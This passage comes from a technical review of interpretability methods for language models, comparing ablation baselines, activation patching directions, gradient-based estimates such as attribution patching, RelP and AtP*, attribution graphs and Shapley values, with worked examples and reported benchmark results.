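Random neurons are also a weak control, since most of them may be nearly inactive. Yavuz's methods include a better control, highly active neurons with a low estimated effect, but the paper gives no result for it, so we can't tell how much zeroing equally active neurons would have lowered the margin. The study is also small. Resampling isn't always harmless, since it did about as much damage as zeroing in Yavuz's second study, which used two-step questions.

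### Resampling and the least damaging constant

Resampling keeps the component within its normal range, as long as the other prompts are similar. It takes more compute because the result depends on which prompt supplies the value, so a researcher needs to average over many draws. According to Ahmad and colleagues, when the prompts are a balanced set of true and false statements, each draw is equally likely to leave the component almost unchanged or to fully reverse it.

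Resampling favours components that vary a lot between prompts. The resampled values can also conflict with the rest of the network, which is still processing the original prompt. Values from unrelated text are especially harmful. In the Mistral experiment by Pochinkov and colleagues, taking values from random characters, random tokens or generated text lowered accuracy to between 18% and 27%, compared with 48% when zeros were used.

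Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two sources of damage. A replacement deletes what the component carried about the prompt, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. A value from "The parent", for example, removes the evidence for a plural subject and adds evidence for a singular one. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component with the constant that does the least damage on average:

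$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, v \leftarrow a),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the altered model's output is from the original. Zero and the mean are also constants, and resampling picks a constant at random, so none of them can do less damage than $a^*$. All of them remove everything the component carried about the prompt. Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond that of $a^*$ comes from spoofing.

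The comparison of methods covered every attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small, using the Mary-and-John task. In the matched prompts, random names replaced the original ones.

| Replacement | Damage from the best constant, as a share of the damage from this replacement (median) | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled value | 17.7% | 0.828 |
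| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

They argue that almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from the choice of zero as the replacement value. The ranking by best constant also agreed most closely with the ranking by matched prompts, which makes it useful when a task has no natural matched prompts.

Researchers have to find the constants by gradient descent, and the best constants depend on which components the researchers ablate. This makes the method impractical for searches that test thousands of candidate circuits separately. Even the best constant may carry some misleading information, since a component may have no neutral value.

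### What the comparison prompt changes

A matched prompt lets the researcher choose which information to change. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that process the landmark, while patching from the same sentence in Italian finds components that process the language. Patching has no effect on the output for components that respond identically to both prompts, like neuron A in the thirteen-neuron example.

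Much of the current advice on making these prompts comes from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023). It compares two ways of corrupting a prompt: adding random noise to the vectors of its key words, and replacing those words with similar ones. For each, Zhang and Nanda copied activations from the original run into the corrupted run and measured how much of the original answer returned.

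On 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at a time produced a clear peak in effect around layer 16 when the prompts were corrupted with noise, but a barely visible one when words were replaced. The peak was two to five times higher with noise across different numbers of restored layers. The two methods also picked out different attention heads in the Mary-and-John task.

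Noise may give misleading results because it disrupts parts of the model that the researcher didn't mean to change. On intact prompts, the heads that copy the answer to the output gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After noise, they gave 0.26 to one of the two names and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that guide them brought back the whole margin after a word was replaced, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but they recommend word replacement wherever possible. On some arithmetic tasks, word replacement gave a sharper peak than noise.

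Li and Janson later repeated the factual experiment with a trained constant in place of the noise. Restoring five attention layers at the last token recovered up to 42.6% of the answer's probability, compared with 20.2% under noise. Over a range of layers that seemed unimportant, the average recovery fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. So the weak effects seen in nearly every layer under noise may partly be an artefact of the noise.

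The choice of which words to change also affects which heads are found. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the repeated name in the Mary-and-John sentences, they missed most of the three heads that copy the answer. Almost every method they tried found all three when they changed the first two names instead. They therefore suggest changing different words in turn.

Sometimes the choice of intervention doesn't affect which component ranks first. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first MLP block of GPT-2 small ranked first for factual recall whether its values were replaced with swapped values, zeros or means. But this is an easy case, because the block strongly affects GPT-2's output on any task, as Zhang and Nanda note.

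Matched prompts take effort to write because they usually need the same words in the same positions, except where the researcher wants a difference. Li and Janson doubt that suitable pairs exist for every behaviour, especially broad ones. Patching can also produce the unnatural activations described earlier, and Grant and colleagues left open how to tell in general when these are harmful. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that the problem is hard because nobody knows in advance which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

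### The two directions of patching

We can patch between the two prompts in either direction. In *noising*, we run the model on "The parents" and give one component its value from "The parent". If the margin falls, the component's original value was necessary to maintain the answer. In *denoising*, we run the model on "The parent" and give the component its value from "The parents". If the margin rises to its level on "The parents", that value was sufficient to restore the answer. Despite the names, neither direction requires random noise.

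The results can differ because the rest of the network is in a different state. Suppose the margin is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and only components A and B matter.

| How A and B work together | Corrupted value of A in the clean run | Clean value of A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs both | falls by 3 | no change |
| Either is enough | no change | rises by 3 |
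| Each adds 1.5 | falls by 1.5 | rises by 1.5 |

A researcher who uses only the first direction will miss A when B can replace it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* proves the general version and notes that most automated methods for finding circuits use only that direction.

Restoring one component can bring back the answer even when the answer also depends on other components. A late neuron's value copied from the clean run already reflects everything the earlier layers did there. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" forward, and a later neuron combines it with "Peace". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, but corrupting either the head or the neuron destroys it.

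Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a formula for the gap. Let $m(x; v)$ be the margin on the clean prompt with the component's clean value, and let $x'$ and $v'$ be the corrupted prompt and value. The fall in the first direction minus the rise in the second is

$$m(x; v) - m(x; v') - m(x'; v) + m(x'; v').$$

This interaction is 3 in the first row of the table, −3 in the second and 0 in the third. Its size is provably at most the product of three quantities. These are how much the patched component changes between the prompts, how much everything that bypasses it changes, and how sharply the function computed by the rest of the network curves. Similar prompts keep the first two small.

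The experiments support this. In GPT-2 small, the two directions ranked attention heads almost identically on subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word (rank correlation 0.996). On the Mary-and-John task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three unrelated names was 0.15.

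With unrelated names, each direction missed a different part of the known circuit. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues restored clean values, one of the heads that copy the answer ranked first, but only one of the nine early heads that help detect the repeated name was in the top 26. When they inserted corrupted values, all nine were in the top 26, but the copying head ranked twelfth. Using more similar prompts, with the names swapped, wouldn't have solved this, because even inserting corrupted values would then have left out four of the nine early heads, including one that had ranked second.

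For a narrow comparison such as "parents" versus "parent", one direction is therefore probably enough to rank the candidates. If the prompts differ more, researchers should use both directions and look closely at components that rank high in only one.

### Margin, probability or accuracy

The output measure can also change which components seem important. Adding 2 to an answer's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which raises its probability from 0.1% to 0.7%, or from 27% to 73%. Measured by probability, the same contribution therefore looks small or large depending on what the other components have contributed.

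Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the corrupted prompt gave the correct name a probability of only 3%, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 3 percentage points. Their detection threshold was about 2.7 points. One of the two known harmful heads lowered the probability by 2.2 points and went undetected, although they detected it using the margin. When they replaced all three names, the corrupted prompt's probability fell to 0.05%, and measuring probability missed both heads.

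Accuracy is even less sensitive, because it changes only when an answer flips. None of the subsets in Yavuz's first study removed even half of the margin, so all twelve neurons would have scored zero on accuracy. Heimersheim and Nanda consider accuracy more suitable for confirming a finished circuit, when the goal is to check whether the model still gets the answer right.

An intervention that damages the model indiscriminately can raise the margin just by lowering the wrong answer's logit, which is usually the higher of the two on a corrupted prompt. Checking the two logits separately exposes this. The margin also ignores every other possible answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence includes them all by comparing the model's whole output distribution before and after the intervention, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the behaviour.

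### Matching the intervention to the aim

| Aim | Comparison prompt | Replacement value |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether the model needs a component's output at all | none | zero, with the mean as a check for a steady signal |
| Find components whose variation matters across a task | a balanced set of prompts from the task | the mean, or the least damaging constant |
| Test whether a component carries information specific to one prompt | other prompts of the same kind with different answers | resampled values, averaged over many draws |
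| Explain one difference, such as singular or plural | a prompt that differs only in that respect | the value from that prompt |
| Find as much of a mechanism as possible | several prompts, each with a different change | values from each prompt, patched in both directions |

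## Scoring every candidate and measuring the best ones

Patching one component on one pair of prompts takes one run of the model, so measuring every candidate takes one run per candidate. In *AtP*, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron positions for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, counting each neuron once per token. If the model could run a hundred times per second, which is a generous assumption, patching them all would take about ten months for a single pair of prompts.

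Patching every neuron takes a lot of compute even for short prompts in smaller models. "The parents" and "The parent" differ only in the last token, so we can ignore the earlier tokens, where every activation is the same. Llama 3.1 8B still has about 459,000 neurons at that last token. Patching each of them on 300 pairs, the number that Arora and colleagues used for each sentence type, would take about 138 million runs. Researchers therefore estimate all the effects first and measure only those with the largest estimates.

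### Estimate, rank, measure

The estimate described earlier is usually called *attribution patching*. It multiplies the change in a component's activation by the margin's sensitivity to that activation. The full procedure has six steps.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store every activation $a$.
2. Run it on the comparison prompt and store every activation $\tilde a$.
3. Run one backward pass from the margin on the original prompt. Training uses the same algorithm to get gradients for the weights, but here we keep the gradients for the activations.
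4. Multiply the change by the gradient for every component. If the activation is a vector, add up the products over its entries.
5. Repeat for every pair of prompts, average the absolute values and sort the components.
6. Patch the components at the top of the list one at a time, and replace their estimates with the measured effects.

A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the estimates for one pair take about as much as four forward passes, regardless of the number of components. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda works this out for the attention heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. Patching each head at each token would take 120,000 runs, so the estimate is about 30,000 times faster. In the Llama example, the estimates take 600 forward and 300 backward passes. Measuring the top 1,000 neurons on all 300 pairs adds 300,000 runs, about 0.2% of the number needed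 to patch everything.

The ranking depends on the order of averaging and taking absolute values. If a neuron raises the margin by 0.5 on half the pairs and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half, its average effect is zero. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging, which keeps this neuron near the top of the list. Marks and colleagues average first, which favours components that push in the same direction on every prompt.

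The output measure also needs a nonzero gradient at the original activations. The margin has one, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's original output is at its minimum of zero there, so its gradient with respect to every activation is zero.

Overestimates do little harm because step 6 corrects them by measuring the component. Underestimates are worse because they can put a component so far down the list that it never gets measured. Most work on improving the first stage therefore tries to reduce false negatives, which are components with a large effect but a small estimate.

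### A component with a gradient of zero

Suppose the margin depends on one activation through

$$m = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - a).$$

The margin rises with the component's activation $a$ until $a$ reaches 1, then stays at 1. The activation is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the comparison prompt, so patching the component lowers the margin from 1 to 0, a true effect of 1. But the curve is flat at $a = 2$, so the gradient is 0 and attribution patching estimates an effect of 0.

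We could also estimate the effect of patching in the other direction, from 0 to 2. The gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimate is 2, twice the true effect. This error is much less serious, because the component would rank high and we would then measure it. The second estimate needs only one more backward pass, on the comparison prompt.

*Integrated gradients* replaces the gradient at one end with its average along the way:

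$$\hat\Delta_{\text{IG}} = (\tilde a - a)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a + \frac{k}{N}(\tilde a - a)}.$$

With ten steps, the points in the example are 1.8, 1.6 and so on down to 0. The gradient is 0 at the first five and 1 at the last five. (The gradient at exactly 1 is ambiguous, and software usually takes it as 0.) The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of −2 gives −1, so the method recovers the full fall of 1. If we move only one component, enough steps will always recover its true effect, because integrating a derivative gives the total change.

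Doing this for every component separately would take more compute than patching them, so researchers move many components together, in one of two ways. Marks and colleagues move the activations within one part of the model at a time. This takes $N$ passes for each part, so the total grows with the model's depth as well as the number of steps. The other method moves the input vectors gradually from one prompt to the other and records the gradients of all components along the way, which takes only $N$ passes in total.

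Arora and colleagues point out a flaw in the version that moves the inputs. It multiplies a component's average gradient over the whole path by the component's total change, which is accurate only if the component changes at a steady rate. Suppose a component stays at 0 during the first half, when its gradient is 4, and rises to 1 during the second half, when its gradient is 1. Its contribution is 0 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 1, but multiplying the average gradient by the total change gives 2.5 × 1 = 2.5. An older method called *conductance* avoids this error by multiplying the gradient at each step by the component's change in that step.

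### RelP

Relevance patching, or RelP, needs only one backward pass. *RelP* (2025) introduced it, and Arora and colleagues developed the same method concurrently. The formula is the one for attribution patching, but with a modified gradient:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{RelP}} = (\tilde a - a)\cdot\left.\frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial a}\right|_{a}.$$

Here $m_{\text{frozen}}$ is the margin of a simplified model that holds certain quantities fixed at their values on the original prompt. In Llama 3.1 these are the number each normalisation step divides the residual stream by, each head's attention weights, and a factor between 0 and 1 inside each MLP's activation function. The simplified model gives exactly the same output on that prompt but has different gradients.

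RelP needs one more correction because Llama's MLPs multiply two functions of the same input. For example, the product $x \cdot x$ at $x = 3$ has a value of 9 and a gradient of 6, so the input times the gradient is 18, twice the value. RelP therefore halves the gradient wherever it passes through such a product. Otherwise, a path through ten MLPs would be overcounted by a factor of 1,024. After this correction, the scores at each layer, measured from a baseline of zero, add up to the model's output. Integrated gradients must average over many steps to achieve this.

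RelP doesn't solve the saturation problem, though. In the example above, the function $\max(0, 1-a)$ equals 0 at $a = 2$, so RelP replaces it with the constant 0, and the RelP score is also 0.

| Method | Gradient it uses | Backward passes per pair of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | at the original activations | 1 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | average over $N$ steps between the prompts | $N$ |
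| Integrated gradients over activations | average over $N$ steps, one part of the model at a time | grows with $N$ times the depth |
| RelP | at the original activations, with some quantities held constant | 1 |

### The false negatives that AtP* repairs

Kramár and colleagues found two kinds of false negative in attribution patching and designed a variant, AtP\*, to reduce both.

The first kind is saturated attention. A head compares a *query* vector from the current token with a *key* vector from each token it can read. A softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights, which add up to 1 and determine how much the head reads from each token. If only one key changes, the weight on its token follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends.

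Suppose the score for a token falls from 8 to 0 when we patch the key, and the weight is $1/(1+e^{-s})$ for a score of $s$. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.5. The slope at 8 is 0.00034, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.0027, which is almost 190 times too small. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query and key, and uses gradients only for the rest of the model. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

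The second kind comes from cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large in magnitude, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

AtP\* handles this by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the results. In a 32-layer model where the whole indirect effect passes through one layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 30 gives 0.01. After a small correction for the component's own layer, the average is 0.042. This is below the true value of 0.10 but four times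 the original estimate, which may be enough to get the component measured.

Of the two repairs in AtP\*, the one for attention made the larger difference in a test on attention components in Pythia-12B, where the model had to name the country of a city. Cancellation tends to depend on the pair of prompts, so averaging over many pairs removes much of it. The researchers therefore recommend the full AtP\* for a single pair, only the attention repair for attention components on many pairs, and plain attribution patching for neurons on many pairs. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text, so it doesn't seem to need closely matched prompts.

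### Bounding what the ranking missed

No estimate guarantees that every important component reaches the top of the list. After measuring the top 1,000 neurons, for example, we can check the rest for large effects by patching a random sample of 1,000. If none of the sampled neurons has an effect above some threshold, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the remaining 459,000 do, but that could still be about 1,400 neurons.

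Kramár and colleagues get a stronger result by patching random subsets. Each run patches many of the remaining components at once and records the combined effect. They then estimate each component's own effect as the average effect of the subsets that include it minus the average effect of those that don't, so every run provides evidence about every component.

For example, suppose 400 runs each patch a random half of the remaining neurons, and the combined effects have a standard deviation of 0.5. Each neuron is patched in about 200 runs and not in the others, so the difference between its two average effects has a standard error of 0.05. If the difference is 0.02, we can be 99% confident that the neuron's effect is below about 0.14. The bound for all the remaining neurons is the largest of these individual bounds. With hundreds of thousands of neurons, some differences will be large by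 chance, so the bound is loose at first and tightens with more runs.

The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, which is not true if components are redundant. It also bounds the effect of each missed component but not their combined effect, so it would miss a thousand neurons with an effect of 0.01 each.

### How accurate the estimates are

Gradient estimates are most reliable for small components, because the effect of a small change to the model's state is closer to linear. Nanda found that attribution patching worked decently for the outputs of attention heads but poorly for the whole residual stream. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most SAE features and reconstruction errors, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was much more accurate there.

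RelP also helps most with large components. *RelP* compares it with attribution patching on 100 Mary-and-John prompts in eight models, using exact patching as the standard. RelP's estimates were closer to the exact results, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs. A model has few components as large as a whole layer, so researchers can often patch them all exactly instead of estimating their effects.

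For single neurons, the best evidence is the subject–verb agreement test in Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by RelP, using one backward pass, and by integrated gradients, using ten. They found their near-perfect circuit of about 200 neurons with RelP, and the circuits chosen by integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well. They evaluated every circuit in the original model, so the simplifications in RelP can't have inflated its score. However, RelP didn't improve the choice of SAE features in the residual stream.

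An estimate's accuracy also depends on which intervention it is meant to predict. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) tested attribution scores for SAE features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. On 1,000 random features, the rank correlation with exact activation patching was 0.84, and above 0.95 among the 5% with the highest scores. The correlation was only 0.36 with zero ablation and 0.19 with mean ablation, and they couldn't distinguish the latter from zero.

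The two low figures are much less certain than the high one. Sarkar and Deka report a p-value of 0.01 for the correlation of 0.36, which suggests a sample of about fifty features, because with 1,000 the p-value would be far smaller. The low figure for zero ablation is also puzzling, because their score multiplies each feature's gradient by its full activation, which is the usual estimate of the effect of setting the feature to zero. Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between attribution and zero ablation in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they looked at active features on a few chosen prompts, while Sarkar and Deka averaged over 200 passages of general text. A score validated against one intervention may not predict the effects of another.

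The choice of prompts mattered just as much in a second test by Sarkar and Deka, who checked whether attribution scores in Pythia-70M would recover the 56 features in one layer of the agreement circuit published by Marks and colleagues. On agreement sentences, the top 1% of features included 24 of the 56, and the top 5%, or 1,639 features, included 55. On general text, the scores recovered only 4% of the 56. Recall on agreement sentences was high partly because Marks and colleagues had also used gradients to choose the circuit. The drop to 4% is more informative because it shows that the scores must be computed on prompts where the behaviour occurs.

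### The benchmark's circuit track

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark also has a track that compares methods for finding circuits. Each method scores either the attention heads and MLPs or the connections between them. Mueller and colleagues use the scores to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and patch everything outside each circuit. They report the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, which is higher when a method finds components that support the right answer. They also report the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, for which 0 is the best score. This second measure also reflects how well a method finds components that work against the right answer.

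Arora and colleagues added RelP to the comparison for Llama 3.1. These are the distances from perfect faithfulness, so lower is better.

| Method | Mary and John | Arithmetic | Colour questions | Easy science | Hard science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
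| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Attribution patching of whole heads and MLPs | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Information flow routes | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Random scores | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Plain attribution patching ties with RelP here, so the more elaborate gradients have no clear benefit for components this large. The tie depends on attribution patching's score of 0.09 on the colour questions. The benchmark's 2025 preprint reports 0.18 instead, which would raise the method's average to 0.10. Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across all the models in the preprint.

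Information flow routes is the only method besides random scoring that uses neither interventions nor gradients. It keeps a connection if the vector that one component writes is very similar to the vector that the next one reads. In Llama 3.1 it beat random scores on three of the five tasks, but on all five it was far behind the gradient methods that score connections. Methods that score whole heads and MLPs did badly partly because the benchmark, when measuring size, counts including one head as including all its outgoing connections.

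Exact patching didn't always score best. On the Mary-and-John task it had the best score in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but in Qwen-2.5 0.5B it did worse than attribution patching, scoring 0.49 against 0.16. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for exact patching because it is so slow. They also note that measuring each connection alone may not predict what happens when many are ablated together. Gradient scores have the same weakness, so it can't fully explain why exact patching did worse.

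The benchmark gives little information about very small circuits. The area covers all sizes from 0 to 100% of the connections on a linear scale, so circuits with less than 1% of the connections make up only a hundredth of the range. A researcher who wants to find the twenty most important components should look at the faithfulness of circuits that small.

### Direct and total effects

Patching measures a component's *total effect*, which includes everything that later layers do in response. Its *direct effect* is the part that reaches the output without passing through any later head or MLP. Researchers usually calculate this with *direct logit attribution*. If a component adds the vector $o$ to the residual stream at the last token, its direct contribution to the margin is

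$$\frac{(u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}})\cdot o}{s},$$

where $u_{\text{are}}$ and $u_{\text{is}}$ are the vectors the model uses to compute the two logits, and $s$ is the number by which the final normalisation step divides the stream. One run of the model gives this value for every component.

Direct logit attribution takes little compute, but it finds only the last steps of a mechanism and misses the earlier ones. In "The secretaries near the cars", neurons at "secretaries" may provide the information that the subject is plural, but they have no direct effect on the verb because the model predicts it at "cars" and they write to a different token. Only the heads that carry the information to "cars", and components after them, can affect the output directly.

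A component's direct effect can also overstate its importance if later layers compensate for its removal. Kramár and colleagues calculated the ratio of direct to total effect for three neurons that attribution patching had badly underestimated. The ratio was 5.35 for one neuron and 12.2 for another, so later layers cancelled most of their direct effects. The third had no direct effect. Among neurons with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77.

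The direct effect is more useful for drawing the connections within a circuit. If neuron A affects neuron C only through neuron B, an arrow from A to C would count the same influence twice. Arora and colleagues used RelP to score connections between neurons with and without the paths through intervening MLPs. Leaving those paths out made the circuits more faithful.

### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in the last layer have large output weights and almost no direct effect on any particular word. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) investigated how these *entropy neurons* affect the output. Training penalises large weights, so they reasoned that neurons with large weights must do something useful.

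Entropy neurons act through the final normalisation step. GPT-2 small converts a stream of 768 dimensions into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen of those dimensions have almost no effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these dimensions. This increases the stream's norm, so the normalisation step divides the stream by a larger number and all the logits shrink together. The ranking of words stays nearly the same, but the top word gets a lower probability.

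For example, suppose the stream has length 100 and an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 75. The new length is $\sqrt{100^2 + 75^2} = 125$, so every logit shrinks by a fifth. If "are" had a logit of 6 and "is" a logit of 2, they become 4.8 and 1.6. The margin falls from 4 to 3.2, and the odds in favour of "are" fall from about 55 to 1 to about 25 to 1. Direct logit attribution gives the neuron a score of zero, because it holds the divisor $s$ constant. (The numbers are invented.)

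Stolfo and colleagues tested this by setting neurons to their average activation and measuring the change in the model's loss, first with the normalisation free to adjust and then with its scale held at the original value. For 100 random neurons in the last layer, the two results didn't differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, they differed substantially, and in some cases only a small part of the effect remained when the scale was fixed. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2-7B and Gemma 2B.

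RelP must miss the same effect, since it also treats the normalisation as a constant. Ordinary attribution patching includes the effect unless the researcher freezes the normalisation, which Nanda recommends for large components. The omission matters little to a researcher who wants to explain why the model chooses "are" over "is", because an entropy neuron doesn't help the model make that choice. But the same neuron may be the most important one in the layer for explaining why the model is 98% sure instead of 96%.

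### How attribution graphs prune by influence

An *attribution graph* shows which components affected which others on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for models at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing*. They replaced the MLPs with a *cross-layer transcoder*, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and is trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a small number of active features. They also froze the attention weights and normalisation, and added back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, so that the simplified model gave the same output as the original on that prompt.

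The connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ then has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the first feature's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the effect of each unit of it on the second feature's input. These are direct effects, and a feature's input is the sum of its incoming connections. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the team keeps only the features with the most influence on the output.

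They calculate influence in three steps. They first take the absolute value of every connection, then divide by the total for each receiving feature, so that its incoming connections add up to 1. Finally, they add up the products along every path from a feature to the output. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, the sum over paths of all lengths is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

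In a small invented graph, the logit for "are" receives 3 from feature P and −1 from feature Q, so their shares by absolute value are 0.75 and 0.25. P receives 2 from feature R and 2 from feature S, and Q receives all its input from R. Neither R nor S connects directly to the output, but R has an influence of 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625, and S has an influence of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Ranking by direct effect would put R and S last, while ranking by influence puts R second, behind P.

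The team keeps just enough of the most influential features to account for about 80% of the total influence, then prunes the remaining connections in a similar way with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves one in ten features and one in 500 connections. The team acknowledges that the thresholds are arbitrary, and a pruned graph often still has hundreds of features.

In the invented graph, pruning at 80% would keep P and R and drop S. But R adds 1.5 to the logit through P and subtracts 1 through Q, for a net effect of 0.5, while S adds 1.5. Using absolute values avoids the cancellation that causes false negatives in attribution patching, but it can rank a feature with a small net effect above one with a larger net effect.

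Ameisen and colleagues checked the ranking on 20 prompts by ablating every feature and measuring how much the output distribution changed. Influence predicted the size of the change best, followed by the direct connection to the output. Activation size did worse than either. In a separate check, the rank correlation between one feature's influence on another and the measured effect of ablating the first was 0.72.

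Because the graphs freeze the attention weights, they can't show a feature's effect on where the heads attend. When the model completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the graph showed very little influence from the word "National" on the output. The team suspects the word mainly affects attention. A researcher who used the graph to choose where to intervene would probably leave "National" out, so the queries and keys of the attention heads need separate measurements.

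## Choosing a set when effects add, overlap or cancel

A ranking of single effects is enough to choose a set only if the effects add. Suppose ablating any one of ten neurons lowers the margin by 0.3. Ablating all ten together might lower it by 3.0, by 0.3 or by much more than 3.0, and the ten separate measurements would be the same in each case.

### Where contributions add and where they stop adding

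The final residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, so their direct effects on the margin add exactly as long as the final normalisation step divides the stream by a fixed number $s$. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) held $s$ at its original value to make every layer's effect on the logits linear.

In an ordinary ablation, the rest of the model responds, so the effects may no longer add. Removing a component changes $s$, which rescales every other contribution. An attention head multiplies an attention weight by the information it reads, so changes to the two factors interact. If a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 give 2, raising the weight to 1 adds 2 and raising the value to 6 adds 1, but doing both adds 4. Later neurons also respond nonlinearly to their inputs. A neuron that computes $\max(0, z-1)$ stays at zero if only one of two components adds 0.8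 to its input $z$, but rises to 0.6 if both do.

$F(S)$ is the fall in the margin when we intervene on every component in a set $S$. If $F(S)$ always equals the sum of the single effects, the $k$ components with the largest single effects are the best set of size $k$, because swapping any of them for a lower-ranked component can't increase the sum. This is still true if $F(S)$ is always 80% of the sum, or any other increasing function of it.

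Choosing the top $k$ components by individual effect can fail when some components overlap more than others. Suppose ablating A or B alone lowers the margin by 3, and ablating C alone lowers it by 2. If A and B carry the same information, ablating both might lower the margin by only 3.2, while ablating A and C lowers it by 5. A and B are then a worse choice than A and C, even though they have the two largest individual effects.

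### Three cases with two components

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff among players, gives each component a share of the joint effect. We remove the components one at a time in every possible order, record how much the margin falls when each one goes, and average over the orders. For $n$ components, the share of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(S\cup\{i\}) - F(S)\big],$$

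and the shares always add up to the effect of removing everything. With two components, A's share is the average of $F(A)$ and $F(AB) - F(B)$.

| How A and B combine | Fall without A | Fall without B | Fall without both | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one suffices | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The model needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A adds 3 and B subtracts 3 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

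If either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, ablating them one at a time gives both a score of zero, and a researcher who ranks components by that score discards both. If the model needs both, ablating either one removes the behaviour, so the single effects add up to twice the joint effect. Ablating one is then enough to stop the behaviour, but an explanation has to include both.

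The Shapley values are the same whether either component suffices or the model needs both. They divide the joint effect fairly but don't show how the components combine. The interaction $F(AB) - F(A) - F(B)$ does, since it is 1 if either component suffices, −1 if the model needs both, and 0 if the components' independent effects cancel.

Effects that cancel are therefore still additive, and ablating one component at a time measures them correctly. Ablating both together is misleading here, because the margin doesn't change and the pair looks irrelevant. A researcher who keeps only components with positive effects would keep A and drop B, producing a circuit whose margin is 3 higher than the model's.

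Computing exact Shapley values requires measuring every subset, which takes 4,096 runs per prompt for twelve components and about a billion for thirty. For larger sets, researchers can average over a random sample of orders, which takes $n$ runs per order and prompt.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Trained models contain overlaps like the one in the table's first row. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over copying the right name when a researcher ablates the heads that normally do it.

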